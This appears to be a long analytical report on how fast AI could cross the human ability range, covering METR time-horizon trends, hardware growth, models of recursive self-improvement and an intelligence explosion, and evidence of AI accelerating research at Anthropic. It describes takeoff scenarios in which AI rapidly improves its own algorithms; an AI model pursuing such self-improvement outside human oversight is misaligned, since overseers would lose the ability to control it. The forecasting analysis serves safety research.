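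This distinction affects how much compute an AI system needs to cross the range. Practice takes compute, so a range that comes mostly from practice can span many doublings even if every brain in it learns equally well. Barnett says that AlphaGo needed a hundred million games to match Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. That is 2,000 times as much practice, or 11 doublings. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could cross the same range with far less practice.

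Direct measurements of human variation don't establish how much compute separates weak from strong performance. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst people in a thousand on abilities with a true scale, such as running speed, and usually found that they differed by a factor of only two or three. An experiment from the 1960s measured how many trials subjects needed to learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138. The ratio between the young children and the best human group was larger than the ratio between the monkeys and the young children, but the human comparison mixes differences in age with differences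 in ability.

Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with AI's slow progress from weak to strong human play in games. He accepted that mutations cause variation, but thought this did not solve the main puzzle, because a mouse still seems much further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein.

One of Alexander's suggestions is that people play chess on hardware built for something else. He compares them to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. A poor player may use a tiny part of the brain's capacity and a master a much larger part. This explanation predicts a narrow range of human ability on tasks that brains evolved to do, such as recognising objects and moving around them. But Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck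 for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considered that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average performance ends up somewhere in the middle. He thought this was true, but found it surprising that the average fell within the human range so often.

He thought the best explanation was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started at zero and gained four points a year would match the chimpanzee in five years and Einstein 45 years later. But that long gap depends on the AI gaining the same number of points each year. If its score doubled every five years instead, it would go from the village idiot to Einstein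 in ten years.

Alexander saw a less comforting implication of his explanation. If evolution produced such an enormous advance so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

### Language models in the human range

In 2025 Yudkowsky answered a critic who had called his chart completely wrong. He agreed that he had underestimated the distance, but said AI had covered it in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history. He added that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

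Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about how much he had conceded. Some thought the 2008 essay was about how far intelligence could go beyond Einstein's, a claim that language models could hardly have refuted. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the time AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. Others recalled that he had once defined a "fast" takeoff as one that takes weeks or hours. If AI takes years to cover that range, that counts against his prediction of a fast takeoff, but it is still quick compared with AI's progress through the human range in Go or chess.

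Defenders of the chart argued that language models were a poor test of it. A model that learns to imitate human writing goes from no ability to a roughly human level in a single training run, they said, and then needs better data or new methods to improve further. A different kind of AI might not slow down at that point. Sceptics answered that measures such as the time horizon had kept rising at least as fast after developers moved beyond simple imitation.

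Alexander's idea about uneven abilities seems to fit language models better than it fitted chess programs. By 2025, language models had far more knowledge than any person, but they still failed at long projects that a mediocre professional could finish. A model with such uneven abilities can stay in the human range on average for years, even if it crosses that range quickly on each skill. It can't do a job that needs all of those skills until the last one is good enough.

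On some skills, AI systems crossed the human range quickly. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours that AI systems were "marching through the human regime in math". That summer, two systems based on language models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Less than a year earlier, people had been arguing over whether such models could reason. Greenblatt also looked at Codeforces, a competitive programming site, where o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation above the model before it. Two standard deviations separate an average competitor from the top 2% or 3%, and OpenAI released o1-preview and o3 about seven months apart.

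Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that ten times the effective compute moves an AI system up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the members of a profession. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the range of human IQ, from three standard deviations below average to three above, spans close to two orders of magnitude of effective training compute, or about three standard deviations per tenfold increase.

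| Gain from ten times the effective compute | Compute needed for six standard deviations | Time if it doubles every 24 months | Time at 15-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 100,000-fold (17 doublings) | 33 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 standard deviations | 100-fold (6.6 doublings) | 13 years | 1.7 years |

The two estimates describe different groups of people, and neither is a measurement. But choosing one over the other changes the crossing time by only a factor of two and a half, compared with a factor of nearly eight for the choice between the two growth rates.

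Greenblatt also guessed that each doubling of AI's time horizon corresponds to about 0.7 standard deviations among software engineers, which allows a rough check on his other figure. In the experiments of Whitfill and colleagues, a doubling took 4.6 times the training compute, so ten times the compute would add about 1.1 standard deviations, close to that figure. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, AI would gain 2.3 standard deviations a year, enough to go from an average engineer to the top 1%. Greenblatt called the 0.7 a wild guess and doubted that the conversion meant much, because the mix of skills in the AI systems of 2025 was so different from any engineer's.

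The top of the range may be narrower than these averages suggest. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that doubling training compute is intuitively a bigger change than going from 5.4 to 6.4 standard deviations above average. If so, the last step to Einstein's level would take less than one doubling. But the post's author is not sure that doubling the compute would turn a great physics professor into Einstein, and there are too few people at that level to check.

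## Whether capability has outpaced hardware

Since 2023, growth in AI hardware has slowed while AI systems have improved faster. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year. In November 2026, it estimated that they doubled about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

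Developers now appear to get much more capability out of each hardware doubling. If so, a forecast that assumes fixed returns to compute will overestimate how long AI needs to cross the human range. The reliability of this comparison depends on how METR arrives at its numbers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR based its March 2025 estimate on 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

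METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to each agent's results:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the human time for a task and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are even when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. At that value, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by 45%. The researchers then plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The slope of a straight line through the points gives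 the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with that horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

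METR's task lengths are also based on how long the work takes somebody new to the project. On a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that METR counts as two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

### When progress sped up

The seven-month figure is an average over 2019 to 2025, but the pace probably changed around 2024 and has roughly held since. In METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, the original tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but only 109 days for models released since 2024. The shorter doubling time is 3.6 months, the same as the November 2026 figure.

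By early 2026 the best models could do nearly every task in METR's collection, and METR regarded any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the people METR tested when the tasks involve coding and optimisation.

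Models did less well on tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, which it can't do for a choice of research direction. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 3.6-month figure is for work that a machine can score.

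### Why horizons from different task sets don't divide

A growth rate calculated from two published horizons can be misleading if they were measured on different sets of tasks. METR's January revision enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the table compares the same two models on both sets.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
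| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Ratio | 16 | 59 |
| Implied doubling time | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |

The models had not changed, though METR had also switched to new testing software, which made a small difference. Across all models since 2023, the revision shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

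Calculating a doubling time from horizons on two different task sets is worse still, because the result doesn't measure the rate of progress. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on the older tasks. Going from there to 27 hours on the new tasks nine months later is 1.2 doublings, or one every 7.7 months, which makes it look as though progress had slowed by half. Starting instead from the 50 minutes that Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 gives a doubling every four months.

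The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, going from the low end to the high end takes 13 months. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. In January she had forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this forecast was much too low. The 27 hours reported in November looks close to her original forecast, but it was measured on different tasks, so we can't use it to tell whether that forecast was right.

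### How robust the doubling time is

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although that time is often based on a few attempts or an estimate. In the January collection, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in these times through to its results.

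The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. This correction is substantial because people often failed, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original collection.

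The two results are compatible. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the line through their logarithms shifts but keeps its slope. Even a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. If the people timed on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks, a rise from one hour to 16 would amount to five doublings instead of four. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 2.9 months. This bias would mean that METR had understated the pace.

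In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing its own statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. It added that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models failed fewer of its tasks.

How long a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

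The leading models passed through that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, in early 2025. Some of the acceleration that METR dates to 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The scale can't explain the rapid doublings since then, because Fithian found the relationship close to regular for longer tasks.

None of this is much help in predicting what happens next. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the January data about equally well, and the curves diverge sharply after the present.

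### A second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to check the change of pace because it does not depend on how long tasks take people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Up to April 2024, the best models gained 0.35 units of capability a year. After that, they gained 0.69 units a year, almost twice as much.

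The same work found that capability on this scale predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizons fairly well. On that relationship, the earlier pace corresponds to horizons doubling every 6.4 months and the later pace to doubling every 3.3 months. These figures are close to METR's own estimates of seven and 3.6 months, and the acceleration in the index does not depend on METR's task timings.

The method for finding such bends often gives false positives, reporting an acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. But METR's horizons had already suggested a speed-up in 2024, so a coincidence seems unlikely. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the index. That is above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra series.

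### Hardware doublings in a tenfold rise

A tenfold rise takes 23 months with a doubling every seven months, and a year with a doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows how many times hardware doubles in each period at recent growth rates.

| Hardware series | Doublings in 23 months | Doublings in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2.6 | 1.3 |
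| Compute in the largest training runs | 4.5 | 2.3 |

A tenfold rise in time horizon now coincides with about 1.3 doublings of computing power sold, or 2.5 times as much. The table only shows how both series changed over the same months, so it does not establish that buying 2.5 times as many chips makes horizons ten times longer.

A doubling in human hours isn't directly comparable to a doubling in FLOP, so the faster doubling of horizons means little by itself. The more significant change is that the number of hardware doublings per tenfold rise in horizons has roughly halved. This comparison is least reliable for training compute, the most relevant series, because its recent growth is the least certain.

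### What could account for the gap

If capability has outpaced hardware, the returns to compute may have become steeper. Algorithms may have improved faster, or developers may be using more compute on each model in ways that the hardware series don't capture, such as letting it think longer when it answers. A new training method could cause all three changes at once. We can't tell these causes apart from smooth curves of capability and hardware over time.

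Whitfill and colleagues tried to separate them with the slope they had measured for training compute. Counting growth in doublings per year, their equation is

growth in horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + gain from algorithms)

For models up to 2025, this implied that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given horizon by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

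The recent pace implies a much larger contribution from algorithms. Horizons now double 3.3 times a year, and training compute, which doubles 2.3 times a year, accounts for only about one of those doublings. To supply the rest, algorithmic efficiency would have to double five times a year, a 32-fold saving in compute. That is barely inside the interval. Either algorithms have improved extraordinarily fast, or the slope of 0.454, which comes from models trained in 2024, no longer holds.

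*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a similar method and reached a central estimate of sixfold savings in training compute a year. With compute held fixed, better algorithms alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the average gain of 0.55. But the three families of models behind the estimate give very different results, and the plausible range runs from no savings to 50-fold. Part of the savings may also depend on larger compute budgets, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests.

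Whitfill and colleagues also used their framework to make forecasts. They assumed that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which takes compute, so halving the growth of a developer's research compute would halve the growth of its models' horizons. Accounting for the work of human researchers shrank this reduction only from 50% to about 45%. Under OpenAI's spending projections, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

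If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, a working month, by about September 2027. The slowdown in world chip sales is compatible with the framework, because a single developer's compute can grow faster than the industry's. But the forecast assumed a constant rate of progress from 2019 to 2025, and both METR's later estimates and Epoch AI's index suggest that the rate changed during that period.

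The new training method seems the most likely explanation for that change. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, a developer can multiply it by ten and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same tenfold increase requires 5.5 times the total compute. A new method can therefore produce a burst of progress that barely shows up in the hardware figures, but the burst should fade as the method matures.

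People who explained the speed-up this way expected horizons to return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate shows no such return yet. AI's contribution to AI research may have replaced the earlier source of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI now speeds up that research.

### Tests and real work

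OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well their models do employees' actual work. Naam (2026) uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that those charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

He compares the companies' 80% horizons with horizons derived from Epoch AI's index. For the same models, the derived horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the derived horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

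The larger ratios depend heavily on the conversion between 50% and 80% horizons. METR's own highest figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, METR's measurements imply an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, or 27 times OpenAI's figure. The 80% horizon is also less reliable than the 50% horizon. In a January note on limitations, METR (2026) explained that its curve has too few parameters to fit the two separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon.

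A gap of around thirtyfold remains, and METR had given reasons to expect one before Naam wrote. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Familiarity with the code could explain much of the gap. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so if the companies' figures use the times of employees who know the project, only a factor of about two to seven remains to be explained.

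Naam also answers the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible, which would sharply lower a model's 80% horizon. If no one can do 15% of the tasks, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon would then fall from a fifth to a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon on the feasible tasks. To rule out impossible tasks, METR had people complete every task in its original collection at least once.

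Still, the gap does not come only from the 80% threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

A constant gap, however large, would leave the growth rate unchanged. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also claims, more damagingly, that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict. Kwa and colleagues looked for a widening gap in their own data and found that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam's evidence is newer and closer to real work, but it covers one company for four months, in which the METR trend predicts only about 2.2-fold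 growth. If employees gave the better models harder work over the summer, that alone could hide a rise of this size.

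## Feedback from AI to its own inputs

The calculations so far have assumed that chips and algorithms are designed by people, whose brains don't get faster when the chips do. Yudkowsky has remarked that Moore's law would hardly stay exponential if the improving computers were doing the research. Suppose that doubling the speed of chips takes a research team two years of thinking, and that the team consists of AI systems running on the chips it designs. The first doubling takes 24 months. The team then thinks twice as fast, so the second takes 12 months, the third six and the fourth three. All later doublings together take another three months.

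This extreme case assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, that nobody has to wait for a factory, and that AI does all the work from the first day. If AI instead takes over the work gradually, the trend can steepen without a jump. When AI does a share f of the tasks in a research project at negligible cost, and the researchers move to the remaining tasks, the project goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A share of 20% makes it 1.25 times as fast, 50% twice as fast and 90% ten times as fast. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every 12 months without AI's help, the doubling time would fall to 9.6 months at 20%, six months at 50% and 1.2 months at 90%.

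If the automated share of research rises gradually, takeoff stays continuous and the speedup is easy to overlook at first. Going from 80% to 90% automation doubles the speed of research, as does going from 0% to 50%.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Automation speeds up research, but discoveries also get harder to make. Researchers describe the balance with the *returns to research effort*, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Software quality here means how much AI systems can do with a fixed amount of compute.

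Suppose AI does all the research and compute is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so the workforce grows in proportion to software quality. If r is 2, doubling the software takes half a doubling of cumulative research, a factor of 1.41. Each doubling therefore needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time needed shrinks to 0.71 of what it was. If r is ½, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, the workforce is only twice as large, and the time needed doubles. In general,

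next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts each sequence with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14, 17, 20, 24 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 11, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |

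When r is above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so in theory software quality becomes infinite at a definite date. That date is a little over nine years away if r is 1.2 and less than three and a half if r is 2. Real software would reach some limit first. The table also shows that the doubling times change only gradually as r crosses 1. The first three doublings take 12, 14 and 17 months at r = 0.8, and 12, 11 and 9.5 months at r = 1.2. Noisy data could easily hide the difference.

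The table leaves out that doubling a workforce rarely doubles its output, because people (or AI systems) duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines r as the ratio λ/β. Doubling the research workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, while each doubling of software quality makes further progress harder and divides the pace by 2^β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, r is 1.5. One turn of the loop then multiplies the pace by 1.68 and divides it by 1.41, for a net gain of 19%. The threshold stays at 1, but doubling times change more slowly than in the table.

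### Felten's equation

Felten considered a much weaker loop in another of his posts for Princeton CITP. If designing better machines is like chess, the rate at which machine intelligence I improves is proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = k × log(I)

Intelligence grows roughly as T × log(T), where T is the time elapsed, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. A machine with an intelligence of a million adds only twice as many units a year as a machine with an intelligence of a thousand. Since it must add a thousand times as many units to double, its next doubling takes about 500 times as long. In the fixed-compute model above, an r of ½ produces linear growth, so Felten's machine behaves as though r were slightly above ½.

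The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on what the logarithm multiplies. Felten assumes that a machine's design skill determines how many units of intelligence it adds each year. If skill instead determined the percentage by which intelligence grows, the equation would be dI/dt = k × I × log(I), and growth would be faster than exponential even with the same logarithm.

The history of chips seems to fit the percentage version better. Under Felten's equation, designers whose own intelligence never changes add a fixed number of units a year, so progress is linear. Human chip designers had much the same brains throughout, yet by Felten's figures computing power grew 60% a year for decades. Larger research teams and better design tools account for part, perhaps a large part, of that growth, and computing power is only a stand-in for intelligence. Still, anyone who adopts his equation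 has to explain why improvement should turn linear once machines take over the design work. Felten was arguing against the mathematician I. J. Good, who had written that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Felten was right to reject "unquestionably", because whether the loop explodes depends on r, which nobody can work out from first principles.

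### Davidson's model

In a 2023 report, Davidson tried to quantify the whole process. In his model, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and it grows with spending, better chips and better software. Research improves both chips and software, with diminishing returns.

AI progress increases its own inputs through two feedback loops. As AI becomes visibly valuable, investors put more money into chips, training runs and research. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, it takes over a growing share of hardware and software research. Davidson represented the first loop by a date on which investors recognize what AI could do, and guessed it would fall around 2034. Spending has run well ahead of that schedule.

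The length of takeoff depends heavily on the gap in effective compute between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson spreads his probability over gaps of one to nine orders of magnitude, with most weight near four. The largest training runs of 2022 used about 10²⁴ FLOP, and his median requirement for AI that can do every cognitive task was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, twelve orders of magnitude more. He subtracted three to get the upper end of nine, because the AI of 2022 was nowhere near doing 20% of tasks.

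The case for a small gap rests partly on the comparisons of brain size that the previous sections found weak. A better argument is that it is hard to automate only part of a job. The tasks depend on each other and are set up for one person who knows the whole context, so an AI that could take over a fifth of a job, without anyone spending years reorganising it, might be close to taking over all of it. But the gap could also be large, because AI's abilities are uneven. Davidson suggests that people may have already automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, when most workers farmed, using methods that don't help automate the rest. If AI gets to 20% in a similar way, the other 80% could be a long way off.

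He expected research on AI to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. His conservative guess was that by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would also have automated 20% of the tasks in AI research and made progress about 1.3 times as fast. His more aggressive guess was 40% of the tasks and a factor of 1.8. Both factors are slightly above 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of research tasks automated. In his simulations, the speed-up grows from there and shortens the whole transition by a factor of about 2.5. Dividing the earlier estimate of eight years for a gap of four orders of magnitude, which ignored feedback, by 2.5 gives 3.2 years, close to his median of about three.

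The table gives his probabilities for how long takeoff lasts, assuming AI that can do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. The last column replaces his median training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with one of about 10³¹.

| Takeoff shorter than | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research only | Economy, lower training requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
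| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Davidson warned that these numbers were still changing, and that the 10% for under three months was especially shaky. The second column shows slower takeoffs because it measures from an earlier point, when AI can do a fifth of AI research rather than a fifth of everything. Even if capability never jumps, he put about 15% on a takeoff of less than a year and 60% on one of less than five. He put the remaining 40% or so on more than five years, so his model doesn't predict that takeoff must be fast.

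Davidson offered a rough calculation for the period after AI can do everything. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI matches people at all cognitive tasks, the easy discoveries are gone and a doubling takes perhaps a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But training such a system takes far more compute than running one copy of it. If training took 10³² FLOP over four months, a tenth of the same computing capacity could run about 100 million copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each. They would supply four million researcher-years in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

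That calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without slowing each other down. In the full model, the explosion doesn't happen if research is very hard to divide up, or if the few tasks that AI can't do hold back all the others.

### Later models of the software loop

By 2025 attention had moved to software alone, because better algorithms need no new factories. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute fixed and starts when AI has taken over AI research. The results depend on how much this speeds up progress, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson's 2023 model covered more, including hardware research, rising budgets and partial automation, but treated the software loop in less detail.

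Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1, but a feedback loop with a lower r can still produce a very fast takeoff if the initial speed-up is large enough. Suppose full automation makes software progress ten times as fast, so that the first doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12. With r at 0.8, each doubling then takes 19% longer than the one before, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, still take only two and a half years. With r at ½, progress slows much faster, producing perhaps five doublings in three years.

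Estimates of r have influenced the debate less than the models have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judged in 2025 that the returns to software research may be high enough for accelerating growth, but that the evidence was not conclusive and good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get. Forethought's earlier paper on the software loop had argued that accelerating progress was plausible. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both Forethought papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

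In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concluded from limited data and stylised models that diminishing returns probably would not prevent such an explosion. It added that the productivity gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to start one, but that newer systems were probably getting close. In July 2026, two researchers at METR (2026) introduced *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they had written with seven other economists. They used simple models of AI speeding up AI research to study whether to expect an acceleration on top of five years of already rapid growth.

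### Experiments need compute

To find better algorithms, researchers have to test ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. This is probably the best argument against a software-only explosion.

Whether AI research can cause an intelligence explosion with fixed compute depends partly on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives the consequences of different values. If σ is below 1, thinking is a poor substitute, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each software improvement to make the next so much easier that a human team of constant size could have caused one without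 AI. That seems very unlikely, because new ideas have tended to get harder to find. If σ is 1 or more, research effort has no ceiling and an explosion is possible.

Davidson's default setting for bottlenecks corresponds to a σ of about 0.67. If labour and compute start with equal weight, that value caps research effort at four times its starting level, however much labour is added. Ten times the labour yields 2.3 times the effort. With σ at exactly 1 and equal weights, there is no cap, and ten times the labour yields 3.2 times the effort (the square root of ten), while a hundred times yields ten. But each doubling of AI labour then raises research effort by only 41%, so r now has to exceed 2 before doubling times start to shrink.

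*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that, on the limited data available, a software-driven intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The evidence on whether they must is mixed. Researchers often test an idea on small models and extrapolate, which takes little compute. However, some of the biggest algorithmic gains of the past decade seem to have saved more compute at larger scales, and small experiments could miss or underestimate such gains.

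Holding compute fixed also makes the objection look stronger than it is, because the world's stock of AI compute is growing fast. Even a feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion can amplify a smooth hardware trend. Suppose σ is 1, labour and experiments matter equally, r is 1, and compute grows 2.5-fold (1.3 doublings) a year. A human team of constant size would settle at about 0.7 software doublings a year, half the rate of compute. If AI does the research instead, the workforce grows with both the number of chips and the quality of the software running on them. Progress then settles at about 2.6 doublings a year, four times the human team's pace, so a year's worth of the human team's progress takes three months. Hardware and software both still follow steady exponentials.

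### Twice the pace at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside measurement of this feedback loop, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

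The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

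METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, other causes alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast. Non-AI factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Chan and Huamani (2026) also report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is the most relevant part of the finding for the argument about smooth hardware, because capability sped up while training compute kept growing at its earlier rate, or at least did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration.

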